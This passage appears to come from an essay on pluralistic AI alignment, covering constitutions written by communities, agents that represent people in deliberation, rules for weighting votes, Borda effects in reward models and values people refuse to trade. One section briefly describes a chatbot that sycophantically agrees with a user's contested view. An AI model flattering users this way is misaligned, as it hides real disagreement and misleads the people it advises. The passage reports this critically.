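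All three groups finished their constitutions, but their members often made little use of the resulting chatbots. The organisers think this is because an individual can already tell a personal assistant how to behave. They expect community rules to matter more in institutions where one person can't change the system, such as a hospital that uses AI to prioritise patients. This is plausible, but the three trials didn't test it. Because use was low, there were also few real conversations to show whether the constitutions improved the chatbots' advice.

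### Agents that deliberate for people

Because people have limited time for writing constitutions, some researchers have let AI agents do part of the work. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a November study from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested agents that interview people and then represent them in a discussion. The 746 American participants tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone. In another, the participant's agent negotiated with other agents. In the third, called direct discussion, the participant spoke for themselves.

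On a ten-point scale, participants rated direct discussion 7.6, representation by an agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. In the headline result, agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent figure comes from a questionnaire after each process. The same calculation gives about 58 per cent for participants' final ratings comparing all three processes, and 40 per cent for ratings given during the discussions.

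Another limitation is that "direct discussion" meant one person talking with four AI agents that played other people, so the study can't show how much of the value of ordinary deliberation an agent preserves. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, but nobody in the study had taken part in one.

The way people instruct their agents could also distort the outcome. The researchers used simulated people in 5,947 further discussions and measured how close the final budget was to what each of them wanted. Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. They also had more influence when they stated preferences as numbers or spoke later, and when they ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than on four other models. If a family's agents were drafting advice on elder care, a brother who told his agent to concede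 nothing could pull the text towards his view without offering a better reason.

Budgets gave the agents something to disagree about. In an earlier experiment, the researchers asked agents to write policies in words, and the agents agreed at the first opportunity in all 1,000 discussions. This is a serious weakness in using agents to write a constitution, since easy agreement on general wording is already a problem when people write one.

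Agents can also appear to deliberate without influencing one another. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave language models the profiles of Korean citizens and had them debate public policy in groups of six. Between 35 and 50 per cent of the agents changed sides. The researchers then repeated the debates with each agent able to see only its own contributions. For five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same balance of opinion as in the original debates, so most of the change did not depend on other agents' arguments.

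Jang and colleagues also built agents from the records of 498 people surveyed for a 2017 deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. The agents did not reproduce the human panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed. Anthis and colleagues' agents had the advantage of interviewing the people they represented, who generally thought the agents had represented them accurately. But an agent that states a person's current view accurately may still not change its position when that person would. Jang and colleagues suggest using agents more safely, to bring out arguments that people can consider for themselves.

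### The links that researchers have shown

The link from a written constitution to a model's behaviour has the best support. Collective Constitutional AI established it by changing only the constitution, and *Beyond Preferences* found something similar with a different source of principles. The latter study used a language model to turn people's written reasons and general wishes for AI into one constitution, and compared it with another based only on their choices. In a survey, people strongly preferred the first constitution. The two resulting models scored about the same on standard tests, but the one based on the first constitution put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. A constitution can therefore change a model's emphasis in ways that standard tests miss, although neither study shows that a model reliably follows a particular principle.

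The evidence that deliberation improves the text is much weaker. The Stanford forums show that people revise some opinions after taking part, but none of the projects here compared the principles a community wrote before a discussion with those it wrote afterwards. No project took principles from a discussion among members of the public, trained a model on them and then tested its replies against them.

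An experiment could test whether deliberation improves a model's advice. Researchers could ask half of a community's panel to vote on principles straight away and the other half to vote after several meetings, then train a separate model on each group's principles. Members of the community who had seen neither set of principles could judge both models' replies to new cases, such as the question about the mother and the care home. If they couldn't tell the two models apart, or preferred the one based on the immediate vote, the meetings would be hard to justify on that ground.

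## How weighting rules decide the outcome

Someone has to combine people's votes into one result, whether they vote straight away or after several meetings. Community weighting means giving the judgements of different people or groups set amounts of influence over that result. Even a simple count is a form of weighting, because it gives every person the same influence and so gives large groups more than small ones.

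### Four rules and one town

Suppose a town has to choose how a chatbot opens its reply to the daughter. Answer A compares care homes, B suggests sharing the care with her brother, and C asks what her mother wants. The town has two groups, and the table shows what share of each group approves of each answer.

| Answer | Larger group (60% of people) | Smaller group (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| A: compare care homes | 0.95 | 0.40 |
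| B: share the care | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| C: ask the mother | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Let p_1, p_2 and so on be the groups' approval rates, s_1, s_2 and so on their shares of the population, and n the number of groups. Four possible rules score an answer as follows:

Population average = (s_1 × p_1) + (s_2 × p_2) + …

Equal weight per group = (p_1 + p_2 + …) / n

Group-aware consensus = p_1 × p_2 × …

Maximin = the smallest of p_1, p_2, …

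Under each rule, the answer with the highest score wins.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population average | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | A |
| Equal weight per group | 0.675 | 0.725 | 0.70 | B |
| Group-aware consensus | 0.38 | 0.475 | 0.49 | C |
| Maximin | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | C |

A wins under the population average because almost everyone in the larger group likes it. Weighting the groups equally gives each member of the smaller group one and a half times the weight of a member of the larger group, so B wins. That might suit two communities that see themselves as equal partners, but it makes people's influence depend on how many others belong to their group.

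With two groups, group-aware consensus is the probability that two people, one picked at random from each group, both approve, so low approval in either group lowers the score. *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation by the Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, says the aim is to counter the "tyranny of the majority". Polis estimates each group's approval rate as (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2), which prevents a handful of votes from producing a perfect score. If only two people in a group have voted on a statement and both agree, the estimate is 0.75.

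Maximin counts only the support of the least supportive group. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) reports that the online platform Remesh uses this rule, typically with groups the organisers define in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians.

Group-aware consensus and maximin give the same result for the town, but they can differ on which statements have broad support. Blair and colleagues give an example with two groups, of 70 and 30 people, and two statements that each have 60 supporters. The first statement has 60 per cent approval in each group. The second has 30 supporters in each group, so its approval rates are 0.43 and 1. Group-aware consensus multiplies the rates, which gives 0.36 for the first statement and 0.43 for the second. It therefore ranks the second higher, although most of the larger group doesn't support it. Maximin compares the lowest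 group rates, 0.6 and 0.43, and ranks the first higher.

### Splitting a group

Suppose the grouping software splits the smaller group into two halves with identical views. Group-aware consensus then includes that group's approval rate twice in its product, even though nobody has changed their mind. The table also shows the result of splitting the larger group instead.

| Group sizes (%) | A | B | C | Winner |
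|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 0.380 | 0.475 | 0.490 | C |
| 60, 20 and 20 | 0.152 | 0.451 | 0.343 | B |
| 30, 30 and 40 | 0.361 | 0.238 | 0.343 | A |

Any of the three answers can therefore win, depending on how the software divides people into groups. Equal weight per group has the same weakness, and its result switches from B to A if the software splits the larger group. The population average and maximin results stay the same as long as the new groups have identical views.

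One fix is to raise each group's approval rate to the power of its share of the population before multiplying. C then wins with 0.70, against 0.67 for A and 0.65 for B, and splitting a group into identical parts does not change the scores. But this removes most of the protection for small groups. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the population and 5 per cent of its members approve, its opposition lowers the score by only about 6 per cent.

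The number of groups also affects how hard it is to reach a given score. If 90 per cent of every group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.59 with five. Collective Constitutional AI used two groups and a cut-off of 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both needed 85 per cent agreement to be included. With five groups, it would have needed 94 per cent.

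More groups would have reduced some scores by a larger proportion than others, so a different set of statements might have entered the constitution. Because Huang and colleagues were filling a quota of 95 ideas, reducing every score by the same proportion would only have lowered the cut-off.

### Opinion groups and cultural communities

That experiment grouped people by how similarly they voted, rather than by family, village or religion. A Catholic and a Muslim who both favour family care could therefore belong to the same group. The two groups had 708 and 386 members, a total of 1,094, which is more than the 1,002 people in the sample.

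Group-aware consensus therefore protects a cultural minority only if its members vote alike and the software puts them in a separate group. If 50 of the 386 people in the smaller American group had shared a religion and had all opposed a statement that the rest supported, the group's approval rate would still have been 87 per cent.

The groups also depend on how the software works. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations. Polis always chooses at least two groups, so it never reports an undivided population. Each time it recalculates the groups, it starts from the previous result, so the outcome can depend on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, it matched the published number in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine.

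Gelauff doesn't claim the new numbers are better, but he also couldn't reproduce the published groups from the published votes. If Polis had chosen an answer for the town, residents who suspected that the grouping had decided the result would have had no reliable way to check.

Blair and colleagues propose scoring each statement across many divisions of people instead of one set of groups. Their method takes every other statement in turn, divides people into those who approved of it and those who did not, and measures how well the statement being scored does on both sides. The final score is the average over all these divisions. In their experiments, this method was much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's. But because it averages over statements, ten near-identical statements about care homes would make the division of opinion on care homes count ten times.

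### The hidden rule in preference tuning

No one sets weights in preference tuning, but it still combines people's choices by a definite rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a standard reward model ranks replies by their Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies. The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs of replies equally often and that the model can give any reply any score.

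Suppose everyone in the town's larger group prefers A to C and C to B, and everyone in the smaller group ranks them in the opposite order. Sixty per cent of raters prefer A to both of the others, so its Borda count is 0.60. C scores 0.50 and B scores 0.40, so the reward model ranks A first.

Now suppose the chatbot drafts D, a clumsier version of B, instead of C. Everyone prefers B to D, but the smaller group still prefers D to A. A's average remains 0.60. B gets 0.40 against A and 1.00 against D, for an average of 0.70. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B.

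*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 review, describes the AI training objective as an implicit rule for collective choice and lists this sensitivity to near-copies, or clones, among the problems that training inherits from voting. Models often draft several similar replies to one request, so the number of near-copies may be accidental and go unnoticed.

### Failing to respect a unanimous preference

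Researchers in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, judge rules by axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied two of them to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one reply to another, it should rank higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if there is a ranking in which a majority prefers each reply to every reply below it, the rule should produce that ranking.

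The Borda count meets the first condition but not the second. In the example with the clumsy reply, majorities support the order A, B, D, while the Borda count produces B, A, D.

A real reward model must also score replies that nobody has rated, so it calculates scores from features of the text instead of giving every reply an independent score. Ge and colleagues proved that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, standard training can violate both conditions. The model may then rank one reply above another that every rater preferred.

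Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this can happen using an example with only one rater. Suppose she judges replies by two features and cares ten times as much about the second, so her score is 0.1 × first feature + 1 × second feature.

| Reply | First feature | Second feature | Rater's score | Learned score (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
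| X | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.01 |

The rater prefers Z to Y, but the model ranks Z below Y if training limits the overall size of the weights. X differs from the other replies mainly in the first feature, and by a large amount, so the model reduces its total error most by putting almost all the available weight on that feature. With several raters, disagreement can have the same effect as an explicit limit, because large score differences add a lot of error whenever some raters hold the opposite view.

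More flexible models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Pareto optimality can also fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width. They could guarantee Pareto optimality for weighted sums if the comparisons covered all directions of difference evenly and the two replies in each comparison always differed by the same amount, but even under these idealised conditions, majority consistency could fail.

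These proofs rely on constructed cases, so they don't show how often large reward models contradict a unanimous preference. Unanimity is also rare when there are many human raters. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the result more relevant to constitutions, where each principle counts as a voter. A reply might follow every principle better than another reply and still receive a lower score.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violated these conditions less often than the usual weighted-sum model on artificial and real preference data.

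### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that people sometimes cite as proof that no voting system is fair. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent collective ranking, whatever rankings people submit. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
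- The collective order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

The Borda count breaks the second condition, because replacing C with D changed the order of A and B. No method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to the town's four rules, because they use approvals instead of rankings. With fixed groups, an answer's score depends only on the votes on that answer, so a new option can't reverse the order of A and B unless it changes what people approve of. But in Polis, votes on every statement help form the groups, so new statements can change the order of old ones.

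Majority voting can also produce a consistent ranking when people's preferences follow a suitable pattern. For example, everyone might place the answers on a line from professional care to family care, and like an answer less the further it is from their favourite. The town's two rankings fit this pattern, with C in the middle, and majority voting gives the consistent order A, C, B, so Arrow's theorem is not the source of the town's difficulty. The smaller group can accept that the result is consistent and still think it unfair.

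Arrow's theorem also assumes a single collective ranking, but a chatbot can give people different answers once they have described their families. The theorem also leaves out how strongly people feel. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) points to the economist Amartya Sen's extension of Arrow's framework, which allows comparisons of how strongly different people feel.

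### Strength of feeling

Siththaranjan and colleagues show why the strength of preferences matters with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. A reward model trained on everyone's choices learns to favour answers that omit the grants, which saves most users a little time but deprives the poorer minority of information they badly need.

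The same researchers proved that no method that uses only people's choices can always identify the option with the greatest average benefit, even with unlimited data. Ratings, such as those in PRISM, record some information about how strongly people hold their preferences, but people use rating scales differently. The researchers also warn that following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

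Reward models can help developers find where disagreement between raters matters. Researchers trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. In one test, they combined choices by raters looking for helpful replies with choices by raters looking for harmless ones. The replies themselves explained 53% of the variation in scores, down from 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. A developer who saw such a drop could look at the disputed replies before combining the votes.

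### Voting strategically

Once people know the rule, they may get a better result by misreporting their views. If the town uses the Borda count for A, B and C, A wins with a score of 0.60. If the smaller group pretends to prefer C to B, C's score rises from 0.50 to 0.70 and C wins, a result the smaller group prefers to A. The larger group could respond by pretending to prefer B to C, and A would win again.

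Under group-aware consensus, voters can use a different tactic, which is to withhold approval from rival answers. If everyone in the larger group does this to B and C, both scores fall to about zero and A wins with 0.38. Either group can block an answer this way, because near-zero approval in one group brings the answer's score close to zero. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but residents might if they know that their votes will set a chatbot's default.

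In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem is general. When a rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking unless one person always decides the outcome.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways around this. It assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. The first method is to hold a separate vote on each pair of options and count only which option each person prefers. This gives nobody a reason to exaggerate, but only because it ignores how strongly people feel. The second, random dictatorship, picks a participant by lottery and follows that person's preferences. The town would get A with a probability of 60 per cent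 and B with a probability of 40 per cent, but never C, because C is nobody's favourite.

### Extra weight for the people most affected

An adult child who is caring for a parent now has more at stake than a neighbour whose parents are healthy. Wojtowicz and colleagues allow for such differences by giving each person a weight, w, and multiplying it by how much the model's behaviour benefits that person, u:

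Total welfare = (w_1 × u_1) + (w_2 × u_2) + …

The same idea applies to the town's approval rates. Suppose the smaller group is people looking after a parent. A still has the highest average approval if each of them counts as 1.2 people, but B does if each counts as 1.25. Few people could say with confidence which weight is fairer, yet the chatbot's advice depends on the choice.

It is also unclear who is most affected. The mother has to live with the decision, her daughter may have to give up a job, and her brother may have to pay. Frail parents are also among the people least likely to vote online, and weighting cannot replace votes that were never collected.

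A developer can instead set a limit on how badly any group may do. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to each person or group, with maximin as a special case. If the town requires at least 50 per cent approval in both groups, A is ineligible, and C has a higher population average than B, at 0.70 to 0.68. Konya and colleagues used such a floor in their project on mental-health advice.

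A floor is easier to explain than a multiplier, but the town still has to choose the number, and A would win if the floor were 40 per cent.

### Keeping or discarding disagreement

Recent evidence suggests that how developers handle disagreement among raters substantially affects a model's behaviour. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to requests involving gender. About three people rated each reply on five-point scales, and they disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the replies. The researchers then processed the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained seven language models on each version and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

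| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating for each reply | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Requiring full agreement removes most of the replies, so having less data probably explains part of the pattern. But averaging worked much better than using one person's rating, even though both leave a single rating per reply, so the other people's ratings must have contained useful information. Reducing the scale from five points to two also weakened the effect, from 0.242 to 0.198, perhaps because a two-point scale can't record how toxic someone found a reply.

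The rule for combining ratings affected the models' toxicity scores more than the raters' gender did. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's, while the gap between keeping all ratings and taking the majority was 0.084.

Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives improves safety. Their results support this for toxicity, where a lower score is usually better, but don't show that the models represented minority views more faithfully. Advice about care homes has no similar score that everyone wants to lower.

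### Choosing a weight openly

The town can't settle which rule to use by collecting better data. A larger survey would measure the smaller group's approval of A more precisely, but it wouldn't establish whether 40 per cent is enough. Abia and colleagues treat the choice between maximising overall satisfaction and protecting the worst-off as an ethical decision for the people who design the process. The town could vote on the rule, but someone would still have to decide how to count that vote.

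Evidence about how people experience different rules can still inform the choice between them. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary based on social choice methods than by one from Polis. But a group that loses under the more popular method could reasonably object to choosing a method by its popularity.

Every method of combining votes contains a weight, whether or not anyone states it. If the town announces that each carer counts as 1.25 people, a resident can challenge the number, propose another and work out which answer would win. Nobody can do that when the result depends on how many near-copies of a reply a model happened to draft. Critics might still object that a numerical weight disguises a moral judgement as a calculation, which is a real danger if a developer publishes only the winner.

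Residents could make such a challenge only if the developer published each group's approval rates and explained how it formed the groups. The developer could also publish the winner under several rules. The town doesn't need to agree on what is fair if every rule produces the same winner, but if the winners differ, as they do here, the developer should explain to the losing group why it chose its rule.

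## Values that people refuse to trade or define differently

The town's approval rates are informative only if people who approve of an answer mean roughly the same thing by it and accept that someone may weigh their values against other values. Residents may use "respect" for different ideals. They may know of no common scale for a mother's comfort and a daughter's career. Some may take offence when a researcher asks them to trade one for the other. These problems need different remedies, but a weight doesn't show which of them is present.

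### One word, several ideals

Suppose everyone in the town agrees that a chatbot should show respect for elderly parents. One resident means that a mother belongs in the family home, another that her own decisions come first, and a third that she deserves the most skilled care available. The statement would rank near the top under any weighting rule, but it would give a chatbot almost no guidance on the daughter's question. "Dignity" is ambiguous in the same way, because one resident could take it to mean that children shouldn't have to wash their mother and another that strangers shouldn't wash her.

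Better definitions can often clear up such confusion. The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some disputes persist for a different reason. His examples include art, democracy, social justice and "a Christian life". He held that an essentially contested concept has five features:

- It praises some kind of achievement.
- The achievement has several parts.
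- People can reasonably put those parts in different orders of importance.
- New circumstances can change what counts as achieving it, in ways nobody can predict.
- Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some grasp of their criteria.

Gallie imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team specialises in fast bowling, another in accuracy and another in spin. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions", meaning that it plays the game best. Nobody can bowl with speed alone, so every team needs all these qualities to some degree, but the supporters weight them differently.

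A critic could reply that the teams are playing different games and just using the same word for them. Gallie adds two conditions to exclude such cases. All sides must trace their use of the concept to an example or tradition whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps sustain or improve that tradition.

Gallie doesn't discuss respect for parents, but it fits his first five conditions well. His requirement of a shared tradition is harder to meet. Two Chinese families who disagree about nursing homes may both appeal to filial piety, but a Finn and a Croat may have no such tradition in common. They might just mean different things by "respect", in which case a clearer question would help.

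Within a shared tradition, a researcher could split respect into company, safety, obedience and the parent's own wishes, and ask people to rank them. The rankings would show where people differ but not which ranking is correct, and Gallie thinks no general principle can decide that. He also warns that how a person uses such a concept in one situation does not reliably predict how they will use it in the next, which is a problem for anyone who trains a model on past cases.

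Contested concepts are still worth arguing about. Gallie describes a wavering supporter who changes sides after seeing a rival team play brilliantly. Others are merely impressed, but he has good reason to switch, given what he already valued. Gallie hopes that people who recognise a concept as contested will argue better, because they will treat rival uses as worthwhile criticism of their own. He admits that they might instead give up on persuasion and turn to force.

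*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) uses the term "meta-consensus" for cases where people disagree about what to do but agree on why they disagree. The town could aim for that. A chatbot would get more help from a record that some residents take respect to mean obeying a mother's wishes and others take it to mean keeping her close than from a record that everyone supports "respect".

### Values without a common unit

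Even when people agree on what their values mean, those values may conflict. According to *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called fundamental values such as justice and mercy incommensurable because people can't fully achieve them together. For example, a daughter can't care for her mother full-time and also keep a full-time job. But conflict alone doesn't rule out measurement, since rent and food both have prices even though money spent on one can't buy the other.

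Chang recommends reserving "incommensurable" for values that no single unit can measure. Without such a unit, nobody can say that fairness is worth three times as much as pleasure, but a weighted sum requires one. If a developer scores replies as 0.6 × independence + 0.4 × family closeness, then gaining two units of independence always makes up for losing three units of closeness, whoever the family is and however little closeness remains.

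People can still compare options when the values involved have no common unit. They can rank two things without saying how far apart they are, or compare them only roughly. If a mother falls every night and her daughter would have to give up an evening class to prevent it, most people would put the mother's safety first without converting safety and education into points. A developer can therefore use people's rankings of whole replies without assuming an exchange rate between the values involved.

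Joseph Raz described a harder kind of case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains. Someone is choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the careers were equally good, any small improvement to the legal one would make it better. But the person may still find neither better after the improvement, which suggests that the careers weren't equal. Likewise, a daughter may be unable to rank a care home against taking her mother in, and a nicer garden at the home might not change that.

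Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Raz concluded that the options are incomparable. Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, points out that this assumes "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only possible relations, and she proposes a fourth, "on a par". Boot replies that the argument supports Raz. Others think that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, or that the person lacks information. A chatbot should first consider whether the person lacks information, because a visit to the care home might give the daughter a clear preference.

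A person torn between two replies may still be torn after one of them is slightly improved. A reward model can't record this, because if two replies have equal scores, the slightest improvement to one puts it ahead. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person as having several priorities, each of which ranks the possible ways a system could behave. These priorities may clash, as when someone must choose between saving their mother and 1,000 strangers, or none may apply, as when the choice is between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag. If people have to pick, both situations can produce the same inconsistent answers, even though they care enormously about the first choice and not at all about the second.

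In simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. The reduction could be smaller with real people, who might also use "can't decide" to avoid thinking.

Flanigan and Si also identify priorities that no single comparison can reveal. Suppose a woman doesn't mind a chatbot suggesting family care, but objects if it does so more often to daughters than to sons. She might accept each reply on its own and still object to the pattern. The researchers prove that comparisons of single replies can't detect even the most extreme priorities of this kind. A developer would have to ask people directly how the system should behave across many users.

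### When the trade itself offends

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) studies people who reject certain trade-offs altogether. It defines a sacred value as one a community treats as infinitely important, so comparing it with ordinary goods is forbidden. A taboo trade-off exchanges a sacred value for something ordinary, usually money, while a tragic trade-off is between two sacred values.

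In their first experiment, students from American political groups judged ordinary purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and purchases that were mostly illegal, such as votes, body parts and adoption rights. On a seven-point scale, average outrage was 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the others. The mostly illegal purchases outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists, but libertarians hardly minded them. There were only 12 libertarians, but the result suggests that what counts as taboo can vary between communities on the same campus.

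The researchers also asked the students to volunteer for a campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. For liberals and conservatives, average willingness was about 5.6 out of 7 among those who had already read the list of purchases and about 4.4 among those who hadn't. So a survey that asks people to put a price on a parent's care might change their answers to later questions.

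In the second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director and Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. In one version, the director could spend $1 million on saving Johnny or on other hospital needs. In the other, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. Some participants read that he decided quickly and easily, and others read that he found the decision hard and thought for a long time. The table shows average outrage at his decision, from 1 to 7.

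| Decision | Quick and easy | Long and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Money or Johnny: spends the money on other needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Money or Johnny: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| One boy or the other: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| One boy or the other: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |

People thought better of a hospital director who took a long time to choose between saving two boys, but worse of him when the choice was between a boy and money, even if he saved the boy. Tetlock and colleagues connect this with an idea they take from Raz, that some commitments require people to refuse certain comparisons, so someone who seriously considers what a friendship is worth in cash has already failed as a friend.

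Advice about care is a less extreme case than a child's death, but it often involves money. A chatbot that carefully compares a care home's fees with the wages a daughter would lose by providing the care herself might seem thorough to one user and insulting to another. People can be as offended by being asked to make such a comparison as by the answer. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, report that people find it morally offensive to be asked what their children are worth in money.

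Refusing to trade a value doesn't prove that someone gives it infinite weight. Tetlock and colleagues note that people's choices may contradict what they say, and *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade once someone presents it as routine or tragic. "Is your mother's comfort worth €900 a month?" sounds like a taboo trade. "You have to look after both your mother and your children" describes a tragic one, and may be more accurate if the money pays for the children's food. But a company could use such wording to make people accept a trade they would reject if they saw it plainly.

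These refusals are hard to represent in a dataset. If a researcher gives the protected value an enormous weight, it overrides all the others. If the researcher drops the people who refuse, the sample over-represents those willing to trade. A written rule can record the refusal better. For example, a developer could instruct a chatbot not to compare a parent's care with money unless the user raises costs. Such a rule limits how the chatbot talks without implying that care is infinitely valuable.

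### What a common scale changes

Sociologists use the term "commensuration" for comparing different things by a common metric. They study it as a form of power as well as a technique, because a metric can change how people understand what they measure and who has a say in a decision.

Espeland's *Legally Mediated Identity* examines a proposed dam that threatened to move Yavapai people from their ancestral land in Arizona. American law required an environmental impact statement, and the US Bureau of Reclamation adopted a formal decision framework to prepare it. Espeland argues that when law represents a group's interests, it may also shape the group's identity. People who see their land as part of who they are might have to present it as one interest among several to be heard. Good intentions don't remove this difficulty, since the officials who favoured formal decision methods also wanted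 a more democratic bureau.

If a town scored elder care arrangements by hours, cost and satisfaction, a son's daily visit would count as an hour of unpaid care that a paid worker could provide instead. Families might come to see the visit that way too, and the next survey would partly measure the scoring system's effect on them. This is a risk, not a finding about chatbots. A common scale can also correct an injustice, since counting hours may show how much more unpaid care daughters do than sons.

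### Which uses of weights survive

The daughter needs an answer even though philosophers still disagree about incommensurability, and a model that refuses to advise her leaves her with whatever she already assumed. Environmental officials are in the same position. Trainor writes in *Realms of Value* that policymakers have to compare environmental values in practice even though no common metric fits them all.

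Counting how many people accept a whole reply avoids most of these objections. One resident may judge the reply by ranking her values, another by following a religious rule and a third by imagining her own mother, and their reasons don't have to be converted into a common unit. Formulas that add up scores for independence, closeness and safety do need a common unit, which makes them much harder to defend. Votes on words such as "dignity" and surveys that ask people what price would make them give up a duty are also much harder to defend. Giving carers extra weight because they have more at stake falls somewhere in between. The extra weight can be a public decision about who should have more say, but it can't measure exactly how much more carers stand to gain or lose.

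For values that are hard to quantify, *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes that community members write assessments with the help of an independent facilitator, and that regulators formally document their response. The written assessments preserve people's reasons, but regulators could respond to every one without changing anything.

Researchers can also ask which replies are acceptable instead of which is best. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge three replies to each of 107 requests on topics where background might affect the answer, such as the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Three people judged each request, and for 79 per cent of requests a majority found at least two replies acceptable, so training on only the best reply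 would discard others that most judges accepted.

That percentage doesn't show that the accepted replies reflect distinct cultural outlooks, although participants' written reasons sometimes did. Participants accepted about 65 per cent of all replies. If each acceptance had been an independent 65 per cent chance, about 80 per cent of requests would have had two or more majority-supported replies. The percentage does show that people who could accept several replies usually did, which a forced choice would have hidden.

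### Alternatives to one combined answer

A developer may not need to combine people's views into one answer. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) sets out three ways for a model to reflect differing values. An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable views. A steerable model answers from a perspective that someone chooses. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a particular population would. Stray's maximum equal approval, explained below, is a fourth option.

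| Approach | Reply to the daughter |
|---|---|
| Overton | Describes care homes, help at home and sharing the care with her brother, with reasons people give for each |
| Steerable | If she asks for advice based on family duty, explains how she and her brother could share the care |
| Distributional | In a community split 60 to 40, starts with care homes in 60 per cent of conversations and with family care in the rest |
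| Maximum equal approval | Gives whichever draft the most people on each side consider fair to their view |

An Overton reply, which lists the range of reasonable views, suits someone who hasn't decided what matters to them. A long list may be little use to a carer who wants to know what to do tomorrow. Somebody also has to decide which views are reasonable, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers report who sets such limits and whether they exclude some groups more than others.

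A chatbot that lists several views may later ignore some of them. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism also depends on what happens when a user states a contested view. If the daughter writes that only a selfish child would use a care home, a chatbot that agrees at once hides the disagreement it has just described.

Steering avoids guessing a user's values from nationality if the user sets the direction. Sorensen found that grouping raters by their inferred values predicted judgements far better than using the same number of demographic groups. However, steering fails when the daughter doesn't know what she values, or when she and her mother would choose different settings but have to live with the same decision.

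Matching the distribution of views in a population works well for predicting how relatives might react, but poorly for giving advice. The answers as a whole would reflect the population's diversity, but two sisters who asked the same question could by chance get answers that open in opposite ways.

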